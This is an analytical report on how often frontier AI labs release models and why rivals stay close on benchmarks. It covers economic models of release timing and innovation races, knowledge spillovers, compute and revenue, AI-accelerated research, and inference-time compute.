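The formula treats cadence as something a lab chooses freely. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, derive it instead from the lab's profits. In their model, a lab's in-house capability grows at rate g while its released model stays the same. Each release costs a fixed amount F for evaluation, safety work and setting up servers. G(Δ) is the extra profit per year from releasing a model that is better than the current one by Δ. Small improvements attract few customers and very large ones run out of customers to attract, so G follows an S-shaped curve. With an interest rate of r, the lab does best to release when the improvement reaches the value Δ* that satisfies

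$$
g\,G'(\Delta^*) = r\,\big[G(\Delta^*) - rF\big]
$$

If we divide both sides by r, the left side is what the lab gains by waiting a little longer and releasing a better model. The right side is the profit it gives up by waiting, minus the interest it saves by paying F later.

If a lab waits for an improvement of Δ* points before each release and gains g points a year, the time between releases is Δ*/g years. A lab that waits for three points and gains 14 points a year will release every 2.6 months. If its research speeds up to 28 points a year and it still waits for three points, it will release every 1.3 months. Faster research therefore increases both scores and release frequency, even if releasing more often does not itself raise scores.

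Labs also have a strong commercial reason to keep releasing models. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost. They estimate that a leading lab that stopped releasing models would keep about an eighth of its revenue share after a year. The loss would probably be smaller in the market as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily.

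### How often each lab releases

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a release. *The Release Clock* (2026), by the newsletter writer Segreto, counts 67 flagship releases by seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 and then 35. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor updates and finds about half as many releases: six by Anthropic in the year to June 2026, five by OpenAI, four by Google and two by DeepSeek. That is one every 61 days for Anthropic and one every 73 for OpenAI. Both counts show that these two labs have sped up.

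Both also wrongly show Meta releasing no frontier model after Llama 4 in April 2025. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score for Meta's Muse Spark from 8 April 2026.

Segreto found that the average time between flagship releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026. Much of that drop comes from new entrants. When eight labs each release a model every month or two, a new one appears almost every week.

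In 2023 the intervals between releases were long. Anthropic released Claude in March, Claude 2 in July and Claude 2.1 in November, about four months apart. Meta released its first LLaMA models in February and Llama 2 in July. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and the first OpenAI model that beats it in Epoch AI's table is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024.

The same table makes it possible to separate launches in general from launches that raised a lab's own best score. In the counts below, a launch day is any date on which the lab released at least one model that Epoch AI scored:

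| Lab | Launch days, 2024 | Launch days, 2025 | New best ECI scores, 2024 | New best ECI scores, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Google | 6 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

OpenAI launched more often in 2025 than in 2024 but did not beat its own record more often. It set another four records between January and early September 2026, only a slightly faster rate. Google had the most launch days of any lab in 2025, but only four of the eleven brought a new best score. Most of the rest were for smaller, cheaper models or updates to existing ones. Segreto suspects that part of the speed-up is a one-time effect of labs releasing improvements in smaller pieces instead of saving them for an annual flagship. OpenAI's steady count of records fits that explanation better than it fits a doubling in the pace of research.

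Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, took a similar approach with individual benchmarks. They measured the time between increases in each lab's best score on each benchmark. The median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta. OpenAI's mean was 4.4 months because some of its scores went a long time without improving. Ranked by mean, xAI is first and OpenAI is fourth of the five. Whether one leading lab seems to improve more often than another can therefore depend on the choice of median or mean.

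### Cadence and standing in 2025

Epoch AI's scores also show how far each lab's best model was from the top on every day of 2025. The averages below weight each gap by how many days it lasted, and they include Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March, when it first came out.

| Lab | New best scores in 2025 | Average gap to the top | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.4 | In first place | 3.7 |
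| Google | 4 | 3.6 | In first place | 10.0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 8.2 |
| xAI | 2 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 13.7 |
| Meta | 1 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 21.3 |

The three labs that improved four or five times were nearer the top than the two that improved once or twice. Among those three, though, the labs that improved more often were not consistently nearer the top. Anthropic improved as often as OpenAI but was 4.5 points further from the top on average. Under the formula, that whole difference comes from underlying lag, about four months at 14 points a year. Google improved less often than Anthropic but was closer to the top on average and took first place twice.

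Release frequency does not explain most of Meta's deficit either. If Meta improved once a year and OpenAI every 2.4 months, Meta's newest model would be 4.8 months older than OpenAI's on average, which would account for a gap of 5.6 points. The actual gap was almost 16 points.

The smallest and largest gaps show how irregular real releases are. Converted to time at 14 points a year, Anthropic's gap behind the leader ranged from half a month to seven months. If two equally fast labs released models regularly, a range that wide would require six and a half months between releases, but Anthropic set a new record every 68 days on average. The extra spread comes from uneven jumps by Anthropic and the labs it was chasing.

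A year of data on five labs is thin evidence, and Anthropic would probably score higher on an index with more software tests. Zhang and colleagues studied a longer period, looking at 47 occasions between March 2024 and October 2026 when a lab's own release moved it sharply up relative to the five leading labs. After these releases, the lab was on average about half a year of frontier progress ahead of the five labs' mean. About two thirds of that lead remained after six months and two fifths after twelve, whereas a lead that came only from launch timing would disappear within two or three months, as rivals made their next releases. The estimate is imprecise, and many of the 22 labs in the data are far from the frontier, but it suggests that underlying differences between labs last much longer than a release cycle.

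Of the two leading labs in 2026, Anthropic released top-ranked models more often, but OpenAI scored slightly higher. In the top ten of Epoch AI's *Models*, a ranking from September, each lab's models came from four launch dates. Anthropic's dates were 32 days apart on average and OpenAI's were 61 days apart. OpenAI ranked first, by 166 to 164.

### Google: frequent releases without a flagship

Frequent updates have sometimes helped Google. Google reported that a June 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the model's Arena rating by 24 points to 1,470 and kept it in first place. The update also raised Google's best ECI score by about two points, but Google remained 2.6 points behind OpenAI. Google's next two flagships, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both entered the Artificial Analysis index in first place. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that 3.1 Pro led by four points.

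By August 2026, Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leader and outside the top 15, according to FutureSearch. Google was still releasing models often. Fortune counted four releases in 106 days from Gemini Flash, Google's line of small, fast models. They came about 35 days apart, which matches OpenAI's pace in Segreto's count. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June but never arrived.

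Google discarded internal versions of 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. This suggests that the flagship was delayed because Google lacked a much better model, not because it was slow to release one. Most of Google's deficit was therefore underlying lag, which more frequent launches could not have removed. The episode also shows how slow progress leads to fewer releases, since Google's candidates did not meet the standard it had set for a new flagship.

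According to Fortune, Flash moved faster because small models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try out changes at the same time. The Flash releases brought some improvement, with the fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranking tenth. But a lab can release models very often in a product line that is not competing for first place, and a simple count of launches will not show this.

In July, Google said it would start releasing new models and updates almost monthly. In *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, the industry analyst Jim Lundy interprets the change as a response to rapid releases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

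On 7 August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google's AI lab was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of leading again. Two days earlier Google had replaced the lab's leadership, and several of its best-known researchers were leaving. Kan and colleagues also noted that more than 20% of the AI chips Google would ship from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic, a competitor. They considered whether new leaders could start afresh and perhaps buy a smaller lab, but thought Google's slow and cautious culture would defeat them.

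Google then released four versions of Gemini 4 in about six weeks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) tried each as it came out: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and, on 18 November, Neon. A chart that Google published with Neon gives Artificial Analysis scores of 60 for Carbon, 61 for Neon and 54 for Hydrogen, the cheap and fast version. Google's best score on the same index had been 50 on 27 October. The new generation had therefore raised Google's best score by ten points by the time Carbon came out, and the update to Neon added one more.

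So far the forecast holds on two rankings and fails on a third. After Neon's release, Google still trailed Anthropic by four points on the Artificial Analysis index and was below the top two on the ECI, but it had the two highest-rated models on Arena in mid-November. Kan and colleagues were also wrong not to expect Gemini 4 to reverse Google's decline, since Google's deficit on the Artificial Analysis index fell from eight points to four in three weeks. A forecast of zero was always hard to justify, because Google had twice gone straight to first place within the previous year.

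### Meta: a year of silence and a return

Meta fell further behind after it stopped releasing models. Llama 4 Maverick was 11 ECI points behind the leader soon after it came out in April 2025. By the end of the year, with no newer Meta model in Epoch AI's table, the gap was 21 points. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so a lab that releases nothing should fall about ten points further behind in that time, as Meta did.

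Meta's Muse Spark, released a year after Llama 4, was much closer to the leaders than Llama 4 had been. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Meta reported a score of 58.4% using tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, had 58.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 64.7%. These are the labs' own figures on a single test, so they give only a rough idea of where Meta stood. Still, they suggest that Meta made up much of its lag in research during a year in which it released no frontier model.

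After that, Meta's releases became frequent. Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July, and version 1.3 passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index around the start of September. By November, only Google ranked above Meta on Arena. Meta had done most of its catching up on Humanity's Last Exam before the releases became frequent, so the faster pace can't explain most of that gain.

### Eight days in July 2026

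In July, four labs launched models in quick succession. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives their scores:

| Launch | Lab | Best model | Score | Points behind Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | xAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 6 |
| By 10 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 1 |
| By 10 July | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 9 |
| 16 July | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 57 | 3 |

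In early June, only two labs had a model above 50. After these launches there were six, including the Chinese lab Z.ai, which had passed 50 in June. Fable 5 stayed in first place with 60, but its lead shrank from four points to one. The previous runner-up appears to have been Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, so Anthropic's lead over rival labs had been at least four points.

A lab that trails the leader is usually closest to it just after releasing a model. The field therefore looked unusually close in mid-July, when four trailing labs had just released models and Anthropic's Fable 5 was five weeks old. Anthropic then released another model on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, after which it led by five points. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and drew level again.

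This pattern resembles the rows of the first table where Birch launches often but never takes the lead. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI swung between about zero and five points and averaged two and a half. The top score on that version of the index had been rising by about three points a month, so OpenAI's underlying lag would have been a little under a month. This estimate could easily be off by a few weeks, because it rests on only four launches and the index changed slightly during the summer.

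Some of the July models also competed on price, which can be a good reason to launch a model that does not raise a lab's best score. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task on the index, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5, and OpenAI released two cheaper versions on the same day.

### Do labs time their launches to answer each other?

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. When many labs release often, it is fairly common for launches to fall this close together by chance, even though they look like deliberate responses.

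Suppose six labs each release every 60 days, at unrelated times. After one of them launches, the chance that at least one of its five rivals launches in the next two days is

$$
1 - e^{-5 \times 2/60} \approx 15\%
$$

Counting the two days before as well raises the chance to 28%. If each of the six labs released every 30 days, roughly as often as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 by Segreto's count, the chance would be 28% without the two days before and 49% with them. At that pace, three labs would launch within two days of each other about three times a year by chance. Four of the six labs would release within eight days, as they did in July, several times a year at 30-day intervals but less than once a year at 60-day intervals.

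In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had 36 launch days between them in 2025, an average of one per lab every 61 days. Thirteen of the 36 were within two days of a rival's launch, including those of Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both on 5 August. That is hardly more than the eleven or so that random dates would have produced.

Labs may still respond to each other over weeks. Two days is enough only to move the date of a launch that is otherwise ready, because testing a model and preparing the servers take time. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's frontier releases on OpenRouter came a median of one week after a rival's. Rivals released 22 frontier models in the 116 weeks studied, so random timing would have given a median of between three and four weeks. Anthropic had only eight such releases, so this is suggestive at best. Kan and colleagues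 write that in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". Twenty-three days after Google's launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. OpenAI could not have developed a new model from scratch in that time, but it could have finished one sooner than planned.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out how two profit-seeking labs would time their releases if each took the other's plans into account. Every month, each lab either pays to release a model at the research frontier or lets its current one age. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each lab brings out four to six models a year. Each launch follows the rival's latest by a month or two, so first place passes back and forth between eight and twelve times annually. When a release costs 4% to 6%, each lab releases once or twice a year, and the lead changes two or three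 times. For costs of 1% to 3%, they found no stable pattern.

The simulated labs release about as often as the leading real ones, but the lead changes far less often among the real labs. On the ECI, it changed only five times in the two years to June 2026, and Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. The most likely reason is that both simulated labs draw on the same research frontier with no underlying lag, so whichever released most recently is always ahead.

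## Why can rivals catch up, and what would let a leader pull away?

Rivals can catch up because much of what a leading lab learns reaches other labs within months. A leader pulls away only if its own research advances faster than that knowledge spreads. In 2025 and 2026, knowledge spread fast enough to keep several labs within months of the leader, even though some had two or three times the computing power of others. The best reason to expect a change is that AI now does much of the research. But if two rivals both have AI that can do research well, the gap between their scores may widen even though one stays the same number of months behind the other.

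### When the laggard has more to gain

Economists have studied whether one firm keeps winning a series of innovation races or the firms take turns. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) models two firms that compete in each period for a patent on a technology better than any before it. Each race works like an auction, in which the firm willing to spend more on research wins and pays what its rival would have paid. The winner always takes the lead, however far behind it was.

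Since the winner has the newest technology in any case, the race really decides how far behind the loser will be. If the laggard wins, the old leader is one step behind. If the leader wins, the laggard is at least two steps behind. Let Q(s, t) be the value to a firm of having technology s while its rival has technology t, with lower numbers for newer technologies. When the leader has technology t + 1 and the laggard has t + k, the laggard outbids the leader for technology t if

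$$
Q(t,\,t+1) - Q(t+k,\,t) \;>\; Q(t,\,t+k) - Q(t+1,\,t)
$$

Each side of the formula is the difference between winning and losing for one firm. Rearranging it gives

$$
Q(t,\,t+1) + Q(t+1,\,t) \;>\; Q(t,\,t+k) + Q(t+k,\,t)
$$

So the laggard wins when the two firms together are worth more close together than far apart. Suppose the invented labs Alder and Birch are in their last race, with Alder one step ahead:

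| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profits when one step apart (leader, laggard) | 6, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Profits when two steps apart (leader, laggard) | 7, 1 | 7, 0 |
| What Birch gains by winning | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| What Alder gains by winning | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 0 = 7 |
| Winner | Birch | Alder |

Vickers proved that the lead changes hands in every race if the firms' joint profits are always higher when the laggard is closer behind. If the laggard always earns nothing, the leader wins every race. He conjectured that the leader keeps winning when firms fight price wars, and that the lead changes hands when competition is gentler.

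Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, replaced the auctions with continuous effort and chance. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff, which is now their profit minus their research costs. For example, if both firms can reduce their effort once one is far ahead, the saving favors the leader. In some of their simulations, the laggard works harder even though every other effect favors the leader, because the patterns of effort and of the market reinforce each other.

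The two leading AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, look more like the left column of the table. Both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so coming second is still lucrative. Labs further back are closer to the right column. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. The theory therefore predicts that the top two will trade places and that the others will struggle to join them.

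But AI development doesn't fit two of Vickers's assumptions. A lab that is far behind can't take the lead with one big project, and it may not be able to raise the money even if winning would be profitable. *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races* (Delbono, 1989) drops the first assumption by allowing innovations that bring the lagging firm closer without putting it ahead. The leader's position then either strengthens or gradually erodes, depending on the conditions.

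### Free copying between close rivals

Neither of these results depends on firms learning from each other. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) includes copying in a model where two firms are either level or one step apart. If the leader innovates again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore can't get two steps ahead, so it does no research. The follower catches up at a rate of n₋₁ + h, where n₋₁ comes from its own research and h from free copying. When the firms are level, each pulls ahead at a rate of n₀.

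Research at rate n costs n²/2. Let π₁ be the leader's profit, and let Δ measure competition, from ½ if level firms collude fully to 1 if they compete away all their profits. Without discounting, the firms choose

$$
n_0 = \sqrt{h^2 + 2\Delta\pi_1} - h, \qquad
n_{-1} = \sqrt{h^2 + n_0^2 + 2\pi_1} - h - n_0
$$

and they are level for this share of the time:

$$
\frac{n_{-1} + h}{2n_0 + n_{-1} + h}
$$

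Stronger competition makes level firms work harder to escape each other, but it makes followers less eager to catch up, because drawing level pays less. Both effects increase the average gap. With π₁ set at 0.5 and rates measured per year, the formulas give:

| Free copying | Share of time level, full collusion | Share of time level, full competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 17% |
| Once a year on average | 73% | 56% |
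| Twice a year on average | 90% | 81% |

Aghion and colleagues found that, as predicted, firms in more competitive industries were further behind the most productive firm on average. They used British data on 311 firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. But in the table, copying matters far more than competition. Two fierce rivals can be level most of the time if each quickly learns what the other has done.

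The model also predicts that easy copying discourages research. With full competition, copying twice a year cuts each tied firm's own innovation rate from 1 a year to 0.24. This hasn't happened in AI, where leaders keep spending heavily although others soon learn their methods. Unlike a leader in the model, a real one can get more than one step ahead, and even a lead of a few months can bring in a lot of revenue.

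### How fast knowledge spreads

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes copying between two countries with a rule that also suits labs. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose research alone gives the leader a points a year and the follower b points a year, and the follower copies at a yearly rate of δ. The gap then settles at

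$$
G^* = \frac{a - b}{\delta}
$$

In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, so δ is about 1.28 a year. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10 from its own research, the gap settles at 3.1 points. At that distance, the follower gains another 4 points a year by copying, which is enough to keep pace. A follower that did no research of its own would settle 10.9 points, or about nine months, behind.

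The rule explains why followers often come close without taking the lead. Copying helps most when the gap is wide and less as it narrows, so closing the rest of the gap depends on the follower's own research. Gan's follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from copying. Even if the leader stopped completely, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

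*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open-weight developers took to match the first closed model of each new kind. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, came out in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it about eight and a half months later. Among models built to work as agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation.

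That trend rests on only three generations, and the six-month case is well short of a halving. It also measures the time to match an older leading model, and by then the closed labs have released newer ones. Epoch AI's comparison with the models leading at the time found a lag of about six months in early 2026, under the stricter of its two rules. Open-weight labs clearly copy major advances within a year, but it is less clear that they are getting closer to the leading models.

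#### Published methods and released models

Labs learn from one another's papers and from using one another's products. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI's published research on rewarding each step of a solution pointed toward reasoning models well before o1. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation while they answer. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview and published a paper on how it trained the model, which made the method easier for others to use.

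Rivals can also learn from a product that an idea works, even if its maker publishes nothing. They then know which direction is worth funding and can skip many failed experiments. This may be why an advance that took one lab years to find takes others only months to reproduce.

#### Staff

When researchers change labs, they take with them knowledge of failed experiments that papers rarely report. In 2025 Meta tried to buy this knowledge. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered top researchers enormous pay packages.

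It is hard to say how much the new staff contributed to Meta's recovery with Muse Spark, because Meta also promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". But Meta had far more computing power than most labs in 2025 and fell behind anyway, which suggests that expertise was part of what it lacked.

#### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. The new model learns from them how to solve problems that might otherwise have required long and costly training. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Cloutier and colleagues list distillation among the reasons that nothing stays secret for long, but they don't estimate how much of the catching up it explains.

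Distillation is better at narrowing a gap than at reversing it, because a model that learns mainly by imitating a stronger one has little left to learn once it matches that model. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so rivals can't use it to copy the abilities of a model that the leader keeps private.

Theft could wipe out a lead of many months almost at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a model able to replace human AI researchers, and perhaps the model's weights.

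#### Shared suppliers and falling costs

The leading labs buy much of their computing power from the same companies. Amazon, Google and the chip-rental company CoreWeave all supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its competitor xAI's data center, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Firms that prepare training data also sell to several labs. Better chips or data from a common supplier therefore tend to help every lab that can pay, though a richer lab can buy more when supply is short. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

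The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling quickly, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a follower with half the leader's budget could afford the same result about three months later, and one with a quarter of the budget about six and a half months later. These times are only illustrative, because the 13-fold figure is for running models, and the cost of developing them may fall more slowly. But lower running costs directly help followers generate training data and serve customers.

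### Computing power

Labs use computing power to test ideas, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest users among the frontier labs had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled each year, so the last column converts each deficit into months of growth at that pace.

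| Lab | Million H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 5 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 9 |

The order matches the labs' average standing on the ECI in 2025, except that xAI was ahead of Meta. But by August 2026, Google was about 15 points behind, although it had probably started the year with more computing power than Anthropic. Meta was 21 points behind at the end of 2025, or about a year and a half of progress, and its five-month deficit in chips was also far too small to explain that gap.

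A lab's total computing power is an imperfect measure of how much research it can do, because serving customers uses a lot of it. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. A lab with fewer customers could therefore run as many experiments with less computing power overall.

The two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are becoming more alike in how much they spend on computing power. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole of 2026. If both growth rates held, Anthropic would catch up in roughly a year and only then begin to pull ahead.

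Labs outside the top two have a harder time catching up. In 2025 the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, while OpenAI's quadrupled. At those rates, a lab that only kept pace with the world total would fall another two and a half months behind OpenAI in computing power each year. Chinese labs also have much smaller data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, xAI's Colossus 2.

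### Revenue that pays for the next model

A better model can bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which helps produce the next model. This loop should favor whoever is ahead, but it helped Anthropic when it was behind on general tests. Anthropic trailed the top of the ECI by an average of five points in 2025, while its coding products sold extremely well. Epoch AI found that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year since passing an annualized $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI.

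According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Anthropic could then afford computing power on a scale that only OpenAI and the largest technology companies could afford before.

Borrowing also makes a lab's next model less dependent on its current revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and investors later lent nearly $50 billion for it. For the chips, they lent $30 billion with a promise from the chip designer Broadcom to cover part of any losses, and another $4.5 billion without one. The unprotected lenders charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt, and part of the difference is because they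 would be repaid last if Anthropic defaulted.

A lab can catch up on borrowed money if investors expect it to sell a lot, and Google and Meta can pay with money from their advertising businesses. The loop is more dangerous for a lab with neither source of money. If its models fall behind, it loses customers, and lenders have less reason to believe it will recover.

### AI that speeds up its developer's research

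In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It found that the scores of Anthropic's internal models on the company's version of the ECI had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings. METR's estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are.

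METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down.

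Researchers must be working much faster than the overall pace suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out by how much. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power, so doubling it through better methods alone requires finding those methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labor:

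$$
\text{speed of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}
$$

Labor must then increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this estimate to about tenfold because easier ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

If only one lab had this advantage, it could pull away quickly. It would gain 29 points a year while its rivals gained 15, putting it 14 points ahead after a year. Copying at the rate in Gan's example would reduce that lead to about eight points.

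Anthropic's released models show no such jump. Its largest deficit on the ECI in 2025 was 8.2 points. Even from that far behind, gaining an extra 14 points a year from October 2025 would have put it more than four points ahead by September 2026. Instead, it was two points behind OpenAI, and the top score had kept rising at close to its usual pace. METR measured internal models on a somewhat different index, so the estimate may still be right, but any such jump has had little effect on the public rankings so far. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because the public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence its investigators found most informative.

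#### Limits from experiments and training time

Cotra's formula also shows why automation may run into limits. With the same computing power for experiments, ten times the labor makes discovery only about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it ten times as fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions two more obstacles: a shortage of training data, and training runs that take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

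These limits slow the leader, but they don't necessarily help its rivals. If labor becomes plentiful, computing power for experiments becomes the scarce input, and the labs with the most computing power benefit most. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would then have an edge over labs with fewer chips, even if they all had equally good AI researchers.

#### Rivals with the same tools

OpenAI has tools similar to Anthropic's and is using them more and more. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Spending is a poor measure of results, but this growth makes it unlikely that only Anthropic's research has sped up.

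Suppose Alder and Birch each use their best model for research, and a lab's speed depends only on how good that model is. If Birch is two months behind, it will reach each level two months after Alder, with the same help from AI that Alder had at that level, so it will stay two months behind. But the gap in their scores will grow if progress speeds up. A two-month lag is a gap of 2.3 points when scores rise by 14 points a year, and 4.8 points when they rise by 29.

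To widen the time gap, Alder would need something that Birch still lacks when Birch reaches the same level, such as a secret method or more computing power. Birch may even have an advantage, because computing power keeps growing and Birch could have more of it at each level than Alder had two months earlier. Anything Birch learns from Alder would narrow the gap further.

### What each account predicts for 2027

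The next table shows what would happen if one force dominated for a year. The starting gaps are two ECI points between OpenAI and Anthropic, and six months (about seven points at the usual pace) between the best closed and open-weight models.

| Dominant force | OpenAI and Anthropic | Labs further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge spreads faster | Stay within about two points | Open-weight lag halves to three months, or 3.5 points |
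| Computing power | Anthropic draws level in spending | Labs growing threefold a year lose another 2.5 months, or about 3 points |
| AI speeds up every lab that has strong models | Time gap stays the same; score gap doubles to about four points | Open-weight lag stays at six months but grows to about 14 points |
| AI speeds up only one lab | That lab gains 8 to 14 points on the other | Gaps to that lab grow at least as much |

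The third row seems most likely for the two leaders. They have similar models and comparable computing power, and each earns enough to keep investing. If research keeps accelerating, their scores should move further apart between releases even if neither lab gains any time on the other. The outcome in the fourth row would require one lab to keep an important advance secret for most of a year, which no lab appears to have done since GPT-4.

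Open-weight and Chinese labs are harder to predict. They have copied recent advances faster than earlier ones, but they have much less computing power, a disadvantage that will matter more if AI makes research labor cheap. Their lag will probably grow in benchmark points, but it could stay near six months because faster progress by the leading labs also gives these labs more to copy.

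## How does computation spent on answering change a published score?

A lab can raise its score at once by letting the same model work longer on each question, whereas better research and more chips take months to change its position. This extra work is called inference-time compute, and it usually adds points quickly at first and then slowly. A lab that trails by a point or two can therefore often catch up without a better model, but closing a gap of eight points would usually take far too much compute. Most published comparisons use each model's highest compute setting, so two labs can tie even though one uses several times as much compute as the other.

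### Reasoning, repeated tries and turns

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model reason for longer. Before a reasoning model answers, it writes out its working in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. With more tokens, it can split a problem into smaller steps, check a result, and start again when an approach fails. The effort setting roughly controls how much the model reasons, and the customer pays for every token.

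A lab can also run the model several times on the same question. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

$$
1 - (1-p)^k
$$

A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly would have an 83% chance of producing at least one right answer in five tries. But most tests accept only one answer, so something has to pick out the right one.

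One method is to have the model answer several times and submit its most common answer. This strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over five tries raises a 60% chance of being right to 68% but lowers a 40% chance to 32%.

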